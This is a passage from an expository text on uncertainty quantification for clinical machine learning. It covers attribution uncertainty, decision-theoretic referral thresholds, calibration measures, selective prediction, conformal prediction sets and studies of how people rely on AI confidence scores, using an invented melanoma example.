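In 2021, Slack and colleagues developed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that report a range for each attribution. Ordinary LIME and SHAP fit a weighted linear model to the original model's predictions for altered copies of a patient's data. The Bayesian versions calculate a distribution over the coefficients of that linear model, which gives a 95% credible interval for each feature. They can also estimate how many more altered copies are needed to narrow the interval to the width the user wants.

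These intervals mainly cover errors from sampling and from fitting a straight line to a curved model, and leave out the choice of reference data and the possibility that another model would fit the records equally well. With 100 random orders, patient B's border has a 95% range of roughly 0.19 to 0.21 on the probability scale. But if the developer trained the model on only 50 records, the border's true contribution to the score could still be between about 0 and 2.4. A narrow interval means that the explanation of this model is precise, even if the model itself is badly wrong.

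UbiQTree, a 2025 method for ensembles of decision trees, divides the uncertainty in SHAP values into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part and an entangled part that it can't assign to either. As with the uncertainty in predictions, this division depends on which models the developer considers.

*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compared the uncertainty reported by LIME, SHAP, Bayesian LIME and a fourth method on two data sets, and found no strong correlation between how large a feature's attribution was and how uncertain it was. A doctor who trusts only the top feature in an explanation may therefore be relying on the one whose attribution is least certain.

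### Using uncertainty to decide when to explain

Calculating intervals for every explanation takes a lot of computation. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using the prediction's epistemic uncertainty, which usually takes much less computation, as a warning that the explanation will be poor. They tested this on four tabular datasets (wine, beans, rice and bacterial proteins) with five types of model and four explanation methods.

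The researchers first added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs. In nearly all settings, average uncertainty rose as the explanations moved further from those for the original inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, because noise could affect both without uncertainty being a useful guide to how much the explanations change. In a more convincing test, they divided unaltered cases into three equal groups by uncertainty and added the same noise to each. The explanations changed much more in the most uncertain group.

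They then counted an explanation as stable if its feature ranking stayed close to the original after noise was added, and withheld explanations for the most uncertain half of the cases. The first column below can be calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Data | Stable among all cases | Stable among the more certain half | Share of all stable explanations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
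| Wine | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The method worked very well on beans and rice but only modestly on wine. Wine quality is a matter of opinion, and Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noisy labels that left the model's uncertainty more uniform across cases. They excluded the protein data from this test because it had too few cases.

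If an uncertainty estimate takes m runs of the model, an explanation takes d runs and the system withholds a share ν of explanations, the cost relative to explaining everything is

m/d + (1 − ν)

If estimating the uncertainty takes 50 runs, a LIME explanation takes 5,000, and half of the explanations are withheld, the method needs 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 times the computation of explaining every prediction. For a neural network on the wine data, however, this saving came with slightly less stable explanations, as the average rank agreement fell from 0.747 to 0.725.

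They also report that explanations are more faithful for predictions with low uncertainty, meaning that they better identify the features the model uses. Replacing the top features with typical values changed the scores of these predictions more than those of uncertain ones. But these scores are usually further from average to begin with, so replacing the features could change them more even if the explanations were no better. In another test, they added random, irrelevant features to the data, and explanations of low-uncertainty predictions gave those features less weight. This supports their claim more directly, though the same objection partly applies.

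It is also unclear how far the results are specific to epistemic uncertainty. The score used for it is the variance of the predictions made by the trees in a random forest. If every tree gave a probability of 0 or 1 and 35% of them chose melanoma, the variance would be 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. This is the total variance for a probability of 0.35, so the score would treat all the uncertainty as epistemic. Deep trees often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the score may include uncertainty that more data would not reduce. A developer could still use it to decide when to explain, but should not assume that more training data would make the withheld explanations reliable.

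Withholding explanations when predictions are uncertain leaves doctors without them for the patients they most need help with. Mikriukov and colleagues instead suggest using a slower, more thorough explanation method for those patients. That can reduce sampling error but not disagreement between equally good models. Zhu and colleagues also use aleatoric uncertainty to choose the type of explanation, such as an attribution or a counterfactual. When a prediction is uncertain, explaining the uncertainty, as Antorán and colleagues advise, seems better than giving the doctor nothing.

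### Counterfactuals that are themselves certain

Sokol and Hüllermeier propose using uncertainty to build better counterfactual explanations. Ordinary methods look for the smallest change that gives a different label. The two-label model classifies patient B's lesion as "not melanoma". Raising the border irregularity from 5 to 6 brings the probability of melanoma to 0.5, and any further increase changes the label. An increase to just above 6 is a poor explanation, because the model would be almost completely unsure about such a patient, and a slightly different model might not change the label.

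They propose that a good counterfactual should have low uncertainty of both kinds. Low aleatoric uncertainty means that the new label is clear, as at a border irregularity of 9.7, where the probability of melanoma is 0.90. Low epistemic uncertainty means that the new patient resembles those in the training data. If none of those with a 9 mm lesion had such an irregular border, the method should look for another change, such as a smaller increase in irregularity combined with a wider lesion.

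CLUE also looks for inputs the model is certain about, but uses them to explain why the model is uncertain about the original patient. The input it finds may therefore have the same label as that patient. Sokol and Hüllermeier want to explain why the model chose one label instead of another, and they use uncertainty to keep that explanation realistic.

Their proposal replaces several separate requirements for counterfactuals, such as plausibility and robustness, with one idea. But it depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. A set of models with straight decision boundaries can all classify a lesion the same way even when it is far outside the training data, and the method would then accept an unrealistic patient as a good counterfactual.

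### Does an explanation of uncertainty inherit both sets of faults?

Attribution methods have their usual problems when they are used to explain uncertainty. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their method "inherits the same benefits and drawbacks" as other Shapley methods, including the difficulty of filling in absent features. Koenen and colleagues note that the choice of reference data changes what their attributions mean, and that exact calculation becomes impractical with many features. In the callipers example, the lesion's width explained either none of the uncertainty or 0.63 nats of it, depending on one such choice.

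The explanation also depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. If an ensemble's members hardly disagree, as in the example of the child with the mark, no method that explains disagreement will point to the child's age. The attribution could describe the ensemble perfectly and still miss the most important gap in its training data.

The two kinds of fault do not always make each other worse, though. Suppose an ensemble's spread is three times too large because of how the developer chose the starting weights. Every variance attribution will be nine times too large, but the features will stay in the same order. In the earlier itching-score example, the attributions could still correctly identify itching as the reason for the disagreement.

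Like other attributions, explanations of uncertainty can't be checked against an outcome. A developer can test them indirectly by adding noise to one feature and seeing whether its attribution rises, or by collecting more records for an unfamiliar range of a feature's values and seeing whether that feature's attribution falls. A doctor can use an explanation to help decide what to measure again or ask the patient, as the oncologist did with smoking. If a method attributes patient B's uncertainty to the border and a careful second measurement gives the same value, the doctor must still decide what to do about a 0.35 chance of melanoma.

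## From an uncertainty estimate to a decision

Patient B has a 0.35 chance of melanoma, although the model's label is "benign mole". Whether the doctor should refer this patient to a specialist depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and the model's output doesn't include that.

### When to refer a patient

As in the earlier biopsy example, statistical decision theory recommends the action with the lowest expected loss (the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose now that an unneeded referral costs 1 unit, a missed melanoma costs 20, and correct decisions cost nothing. These figures are invented, like the others for this model. If p is the probability of melanoma, then

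expected loss of referring = (1 − p) × 1

expected loss of sending home = p × 20

Referring is better when 1 − p is less than 20p, which means that p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| Patient | Probability of melanoma | Loss if referred | Loss if sent home | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.60 | Send home |
| B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 7.00 | Refer |

The doctor should refer patient B even though a mole is the most likely diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues give this as a reason not to judge decisions by the share of correct diagnoses. A doctor who always acted on the most likely diagnosis could have the highest possible accuracy and still send home people with a 35% chance of cancer.

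The decision about patient A depends on the 3% estimate being accurate. If 8% of the patients given that estimate have melanoma, the expected loss is 1.60 for sending them home and 0.92 for referring them, so the doctor should have referred patient A. An error of five percentage points would not change the decision about patient B, because 30% and 40% are both far above the threshold.

### What an estimate is worth

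Hullman and colleagues define the value of information as how much it lowers a rational decision maker's expected loss. Suppose a clinic has 800 patients, and the model gives 500 of them a 3% chance of melanoma, like patient A, and the other 300 a 35% chance, like patient B. If the model is calibrated, 15 patients in the first group and 105 in the second have the disease.

| Policy | Missed melanomas | Unneeded referrals | Total loss |
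|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | 120 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| Refer patients above 4.8% | 15 | 195 | 495 |

Without the model, the clinic's best policy is to refer everyone. The model's probabilities therefore save 185 units, or about 0.23 per patient. A perfect test would save all 680 units.

The same probabilities can be useless for a different decision. If a missed melanoma counted as a loss of 50 units, the threshold would fall to about 2% and the clinic would refer all 800 patients with or without the model. The value of information would be zero, even though the model is well calibrated and separates the two groups.

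Miscalibration can make the value negative. If 40 of the 500 patients given a 3% probability of melanoma actually have it, following the model results in a loss of 40 × 20 + 195 = 995 units, while ignoring it and referring everyone results in a loss of 655.

### How much miscalibration costs

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor guide to this kind of harm because it doesn't depend on the decision threshold. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and at 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choices with the corrected figures, so the error does them no harm.

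Hu and Wu propose a measure called the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that anyone could gain by acting on the observed frequencies instead of the stated probabilities, taken over every decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

In the clinic, the melanoma probability is 0.05 too low for five-eighths of the patients, so the calibration error for melanoma is about 0.031. Losses are at most 20 units, so the upper bound on the harm is 2 × 0.031 × 20, or about 1.25 units per patient. The actual harm from trusting the model is 340 units across 800 patients, or about 0.43 each. A low calibration error limits the harm for every possible decision, but a clinic that has set its losses can get a closer figure by calculating the harm directly.

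The worst-case loss is also hard to measure. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated model that gives every case a slightly different probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Each value occurs only once in a sample, so with hindsight one could replace it with 0 or 1 to match the outcome. Under the Brier score, trusting the model then appears to add a loss of at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample. They propose that decision makers round the probabilities before acting on them, so that each value occurs many times. The rounding steps have to suit the decision, though, because rounding down to the nearest 10% would turn an 8% chance of melanoma into zero, and the doctor would send the patient home.

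A model used for one known decision needs to pass fewer tests. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that, for a problem with m actions, passing a particular set of m tests is enough to make acting on the forecast the best cautious policy. The clinic has two actions, so it would compare predicted and observed melanoma rates among the patients it would send home based on the model's probabilities, and again among those it would refer. In the miscalibrated example, the first comparison would show 15 predicted melanomas and 40 observed.

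### Letting the model decline

Some systems have a third option, selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer when its uncertainty is above a threshold. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. Answering with the top label has an expected loss of one minus its probability, so the model should decline when that probability is 1 − c or less. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this version of Chow's rule for any number of labels. If c is 0.2, the model answers for patient A, whose top probability is 0.96, and declines for patient B, whose top probability is 0.40.

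The rule doesn't require a fully calibrated model. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when c is 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

This form of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A patient with a 0.85 chance of a mole and a 0.15 chance of melanoma would get the answer "mole", even though the clinic, after weighing the harm of each mistake, would refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 4.8%. A medical system built around top-label confidence can therefore have a low error rate and still make the most harmful errors.

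Often nobody can say how large the penalty for declining a case should be. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) instead limits the share of cases the model may decline, which suits a clinic whose doctor has time to review only 20 patients a day. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rules for a fixed share of cases answered and for a limit on the error rate.

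To compare uncertainty scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the error rate on the answered cases against the share of cases answered. They call this the risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share answered and has nothing to do with prediction sets. The 100 test patients used earlier to calculate the calibration error give three points on the curve:

| Patients answered, most confident first | Errors | Error rate among those answered | Errors as a share of all 100 patients |
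|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 7% |
| 80 | 16 | 20% | 16% |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 25% |

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, uses declining cases at random as its baseline. Here, that would leave the error rate on the remaining cases at 25% on average, however many the model declined.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it by adding cases one at a time, most confident first, and averaging the error rates along the way. If a model gets one of four cases wrong, the area is 0.06 when that case is the least confident and 0.52 when it is the most confident. The area also depends on accuracy. A model with a 5% error rate and meaningless confidence scores has an area of about 0.05, and a less accurate model with useful scores might do worse.

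Confidence scores must also be comparable for the ranking to make sense. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains that the area calculated from its pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average area across its five rounds of testing, because each round used its own temperature for recalibration.

### Handing cases to a person

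The risk–coverage curve doesn't show what happens to the declined cases. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, uncertain images went to a radiologist for review, and the evaluation did not count them as correctly classified. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes two ways to score an abstention. One gives it a fixed penalty, and the other uses the result of the decision a person then makes, which is the only one of the two that shows whether patients benefit.

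Suppose the skin-lesion model makes mistakes on 5% of 80 easy cases and 40% of 20 hard ones, and passes the hard ones to a doctor.

| Who handles the hard cases | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A doctor who gets 15% of them wrong | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A doctor who gets 40% of them wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A doctor who gets 50% of them wrong | 4 | 10 | 14 |

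The model's error rate on the cases it answers falls from 12% to 5% in each of the last three rows. But the second doctor finds the same cases as hard as the model does, so the patients gain nothing from the 20 consultations the clinic has paid for. The patients are worse off with the third doctor.

If moles and early melanomas have the same diameter and border, they will confuse both the model and a doctor who sees only those measurements. A doctor who can also touch the lesion, ask about its history or order a biopsy has a better chance of telling which it is.

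Learning to defer aims to hand a case to the expert when the expert's expected loss, including the cost of their time, is lower than the model's. Suppose the doctor gets only 10% wrong in ten of the hard cases, where touching the lesion helps, but 40% wrong in the other ten. Deferring only the first ten gives nine errors in total, the same as deferring all 20, with half the consultations. The model's uncertainty can't separate these two groups, because it is equally high in both. The system also needs records of the doctor's past decisions on similar cases, which many clinics would have to start collecting.

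### Probabilities or prediction sets

A doctor who still makes the decision might receive either a list of probabilities or a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues argue that these differ in how clearly they point to an action. If the probabilities are calibrated and the doctor has no other information, the only rational way to use them is to minimise the expected loss. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so the doctor has to choose how to interpret it.

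A method with 90% coverage gives patient B the prediction set {mole, melanoma}. Hullman and colleagues formalise several strategies for making decisions from such a set. One doctor might treat the listed diagnoses as equally likely and rule out the rest. Another might start from how common each diagnosis is in the clinic, say 60% moles, 15% melanomas and 25% psoriasis, and divide 90% of the probability between mole and melanoma in those proportions. This gives melanoma a probability of 0.9 × 15/75, or 0.18. A third might prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set.

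With the clinic's costs, all of them refer patient B. They disagree about a closer decision, such as whether to operate at once when an unneeded operation costs 2 units and a delayed one costs 3, which puts the threshold at 2/5.

| What the doctor relies on | Probability of melanoma | Refer? | Operate at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| The set, with equal shares | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
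| The set and the clinic's base rates | 0.18 | Yes | No |
| The worst diagnosis in the set | None | Yes | Yes |

The second and third readings are also based on a misunderstanding of how conformal sets work. The 90% is an average over patients, so it may not apply to this set. A doctor could avoid the mistake by learning how often each diagnosis was correct for past patients with exactly this set, but that amounts to replacing the set with probabilities. A doctor who already understood how the measurements relate to the diagnoses would learn nothing from the set.

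When there are hundreds of possible conditions and little time, a short prediction set can save a doctor from considering them all. Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that clinics should avoid these sets. The sets also have a clear rational use for one kind of decision maker.

### Guarding against the worst case

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider people who care less about the average loss than about a limit that the loss will rarely exceed. For an error rate of α, an action's value at risk is the smallest limit on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that if such a person has only a prediction set and α is below 0.5, the best policy is to pick the action with the smallest worst-case loss within the set. In terms of benefits instead of losses, this is the max-min rule.

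For patient B, the worst loss within {mole, melanoma} is 1 for referring and 20 for sending home, so the decision is to refer. For patient A, whose set is {mole}, the loss is 1 for referring and 0 for sending home, so the decision is to send the patient home. Both decisions match those based on expected loss.

The guarantee follows from coverage, as Simeone proves. Whenever the set contains the true diagnosis, the loss can't exceed the worst loss among the diagnoses in the set. If the set contains the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients, this limit holds for at least 90% of them.

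Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a risk-averse person does as well with sets as with full probabilities if the designer builds the sets for that person's losses. The best sets for this purpose are not always the smallest. Once the doctor refers patient B, the loss is at most 1 whatever the diagnosis, so the designer can add psoriasis to the set without raising that limit.

They tested their method on chest X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia, lung opacity or nothing abnormal. The possible actions were to do nothing, prescribe antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average benefit, but it meant doing nothing for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α at 0.02, their method cut that share to under 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%.

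Much of this result comes from the benefits they assigned, so it is a weaker argument against minimising expected loss than it looks. If COVID-19 and a normal X-ray were the only possibilities, their figures would make doing nothing the best choice on average whenever the chance of COVID-19 was below 43%. Someone who finds that unacceptable could assign a larger loss to a missed case.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repeated the experiment with losses ten times as large for the serious mistakes, which lowers the 43% to about 6%. The average loss from Kiyani and colleagues' method then rose sharply as α increased, while acting on the probabilities did well.

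The reason is that the max-min rule ignores everything outside the set, however harmful it would be. Wang and Dobriban propose a rule for people who want a low average loss but have only a set. The worst expected loss of an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. For patient A, sending home now has a worst expected loss of 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 1 for referring, so the doctor should refer. The table adds patient D, who has probabilities of 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02 and whose set is also {mole}, because melanoma just missed the cutoff of 0.28.

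| Patient | Probability of melanoma | Prediction set | Lowest expected loss | Max-min rule | Wang and Dobriban's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | {mole} | Send home | Send home | Refer |
| B | 0.35 | {mole, melanoma} | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| D | 0.27 | {mole} | Refer | Send home | Refer |

The max-min rule sends home a patient with a 27% chance of melanoma, even though it is supposed to be cautious. Wang and Dobriban's rule avoids this but leads to an unneeded precaution for patient A, because the set alone can't distinguish this patient's 3% chance of melanoma from a 10% chance. Their derivation also assumes 90% coverage for every patient, which ordinary conformal sets don't provide. A clinic that has well-calibrated probabilities and can agree on how bad each outcome would be has little reason to keep only the set.

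### When the doctor has other information

When a model is calibrated, someone who knows only its probability can't do better than to act on it, but a doctor who has other information shouldn't necessarily do so.

Suppose the 500 patients given a 3% chance of melanoma include 50 whose lesions have changed recently. The model has no feature for this, but the doctor asks about it. Ten of those 50 patients have melanoma, compared with 5 of the other 450. The model's 3% is perfectly calibrated, because 15 of the 500 patients have melanoma. But a patient whose lesion has changed has a 20% chance of melanoma and needs a referral. Following the model for all 500 patients misses all 15 melanomas, a loss of 15 × 20 = 300 units. Referring the 50 reduces the loss to 140 units, with 40 for unneeded referrals and 100 for the five melanomas missed among the other patients.

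Hullman and colleagues use this kind of argument to qualify the case for showing people uncertainty estimates. They attribute to Bhatt and colleagues, among others, the claim that such estimates help people trust a model appropriately. They think this claim tacitly assumes that the user has no relevant information beyond the model's. But organisations often keep an expert in charge because they believe the expert has such information.

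The argument doesn't justify overruling a model whenever a doctor feels doubtful. Hullman and colleagues cite reviews in which statistical predictions tended to beat human judgment when both used the same information. Doctors may also count the same evidence twice. If patient B's irregular border has already raised the model's probability to 0.35, a doctor who raises it further because of the border will overestimate the risk.

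The ideal solution is a probability that takes both the doctor's and the model's estimates into account. A clinic could record the doctor's estimate before showing them the model's, then check how often melanoma occurs for each combination of the two. Hullman and colleagues describe this as multicalibration with respect to both predictors. It would show whether a doctor's "high risk" rating adds information when the model gives 3%, but the clinic would need enough patients with each combination.

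### Building a prediction set together

Noorani and colleagues combine the two sources in a prediction set instead, using the model's probabilities to edit an expert's list of diagnoses. The method makes the final set as small as possible on average while meeting two conditions:

- If the expert's list contains the true diagnosis, the final set omits it with a probability of at most ε. They call such an omission counterfactual harm.
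- If the expert's list lacks the true diagnosis, the final set includes it with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They call this complementarity.

They prove that the two thresholds described earlier give the best set. Suppose calibration on past cases sets the probability threshold at 0.10 for diagnoses the doctor listed and 0.38 for the rest. If a doctor lists only melanoma for patient B, the algorithm keeps it, because its probability is 0.35, and adds mole, whose probability is 0.40. If the doctor lists mole and melanoma for patient A, the algorithm removes melanoma, because its probability is 0.03.

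The table shows some of their results, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The expert's list had up to two labels in each case. The researchers adjusted the model's own conformal sets to roughly match the coverage of the joint sets.

| Task | Expert's list alone | Model alone | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy photographs | 80% (2.00) | 91% (1.65) | 90% (1.49) |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87% (1.95) | 90% (9.12) | 93% (3.14) |
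| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87% (1.95) | 93% (1.95) | 93% (1.65) |

People had listed the correct label for 80% of the photographs. The final sets had to keep 95% of these correct labels and recover 70% of those that people had missed. The expected coverage is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the observed coverage.

The joint sets were smaller than the model's own sets at similar coverage, so the lists contributed useful information. But no doctor took part in the diagnosis test. The patient records were synthetic, and the "expert" lists came from a rule-based diagnostic system. For the photographs, the researchers combined several people's answers into one list. The results therefore show that the algorithm can merge two sources of information, but not that doctors decide better with its help.

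Like ordinary coverage, the limit on harm is an average over diagnoses, so a clinic should check the rate for melanoma separately.

A follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), extends the method to exchanges in which the expert and the algorithm revise the set several times, and lets users define what counts as harm. The algorithm's sets can then influence what the expert proposes next. A doctor who has just seen the algorithm remove melanoma from the set may be less likely to suggest it again, even after noticing that the lesion has changed.

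## What people do with uncertainty estimates

According to the clinic's losses, a doctor who learns that patient B has a 0.35 chance of melanoma should refer the patient. Researchers study whether people act on such information by giving them a task, an AI's answer and some extra detail, then recording who follows the answer. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. If the AI is right in a share a of the cases, people's accuracy is

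a × (share of right answers they accept) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers they correct)

With more than two options, people correcting a wrong AI answer have to reject it and then find the right one. Anything that makes people trust the AI more tends to raise the share of its right answers they accept and lower the share of its wrong answers they correct, so whether it helps depends partly on how often the AI is right.

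### Confidence scores without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them also saw a message such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated.

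Without the message, people chose the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence, but with the message they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Their final predictions were not significantly more accurate with the message.

The likely reason is that participants could add little to the model's predictions. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Ignoring it when its confidence was low would therefore usually have made them less accurate. When its confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so seeing the score could change few decisions.

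Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by hiding marital status from it. This made no clear difference, but the advantage was small, since the model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. Each of the eight versions of the experiment also had only nine participants, too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

### Adding explanations to confidence scores

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine new participants a bar chart of each feature's Shapley value instead of a confidence score. They relied on the model about equally whether its confidence was high or low, as did participants who had seen no extra information. Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect.

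A much larger study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowd workers and had about 100 in most conditions after screening. Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions, but the paper criticized them for using AI systems that were far more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that was right 87% of the time. Anything that made participants follow the AI more would have improved their accuracy, and letting the AI decide alone would have given the most accurate results.

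Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, which participants had to label as positive or negative, and on 65% of the logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written reasons for the LSAT answers.

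On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and score, and 88% when an explanation of the answer was added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and LSAT questions. It raised their accuracy on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

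The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they did not become more accurate overall. They still had to know which of the doubtful answers to overturn.

This is good evidence that explanations can add little to a confidence score. But no group saw the AI's answer without a score, so the study doesn't show that the score itself helped. The rise from 82% to 89% could be due entirely to the answers.

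### When confidence misleads

People may follow a confidence score even when it is a poor guide. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on exactly 10 puzzles.

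On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven other puzzles, the confidence was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Those who had started with a wrong answer usually accepted correct advice if the confidence was high, but usually rejected it if the confidence was low.

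Fregosi and colleagues describe the two groups of puzzles as calibrated and miscalibrated, but the difference is closer to one of discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated AI is wrong in one out of five cases where it states 80% confidence, and this experiment would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. In the group described as calibrated, the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which real models do not achieve.

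Differences between the puzzles may also explain some of the 18-point gap. The advice was right on 10 of the 15 puzzles, so the share of right advice cannot have been exactly the same in the eight matched puzzles as in the seven mismatched ones. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibration in the usual sense. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options for each photograph. The AI was 70% accurate for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

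| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 | Not applicable |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

Confidence that was ten points too low or too high on average removed roughly 40% of the benefit of the advice. Low confidence made people reject right answers, and high confidence made them accept wrong ones. Most participants in both groups thought the confidence was about right.

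A second experiment with another 126 people tested whether a warning would help. The researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. They could have adjusted each score by ten points, but they trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and the final decisions did not significantly improve. A developer who knows that a model is miscalibrated should therefore correct the scores before showing them, instead of asking users to do it.

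### Do prediction sets help?

A prediction set shows uncertainty through its size. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 participants. Each participant did one of three tasks and got either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set and told participants what the coverage was.

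The last two columns below give the difference in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations of participants' scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Labels to choose from | Average size of conformal set | Conformal sets compared with no help | Conformal sets compared with sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
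| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in sentences | 10 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Conformal sets did not reliably save time, and only people classifying names were significantly faster with them.

The advantage of conformal sets over sets of three was largest when the conformal set contained a single label. A single label reveals the model's top answer, while an unordered set of three hides it among two others, so people may have benefited from seeing that answer rather than from knowing how uncertain the model was. Cresswell and colleagues did not test the top label alone or with its probability, so the results don't show that a clinic should prefer conformal sets to either of these.

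A follow-up on the emotion task supports the value of small prediction sets. When the researchers used a less efficient conformal method, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on this task, so people with prediction sets did worse than the model alone. They also did worse than the model on names, but better on the photographs.

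Participants chose a label from their conformal set at a rate close to its stated coverage, for example 95% of the time when coverage was 94%. They seem to have understood that the sets usually, but not always, contained the correct label.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Large language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how such explanations affect 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 descriptions of patients and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right in about 73% of cases. The main measure was the probability that students gave to the correct drug.

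Explanations raised this probability by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the overall effect was a gain of 3.3 points. (Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points in its abstract, but 6.3 and 4.9 in its table of results.)

The experiment also varied how the AI's uncertainty was shown. Half of the students saw one recommended drug, while the others saw the top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The last column below is the average of the first two columns, weighted by how often the AI was right.

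| Advice | Probability given to the correct drug when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 68% |
| One drug, with an explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72% |
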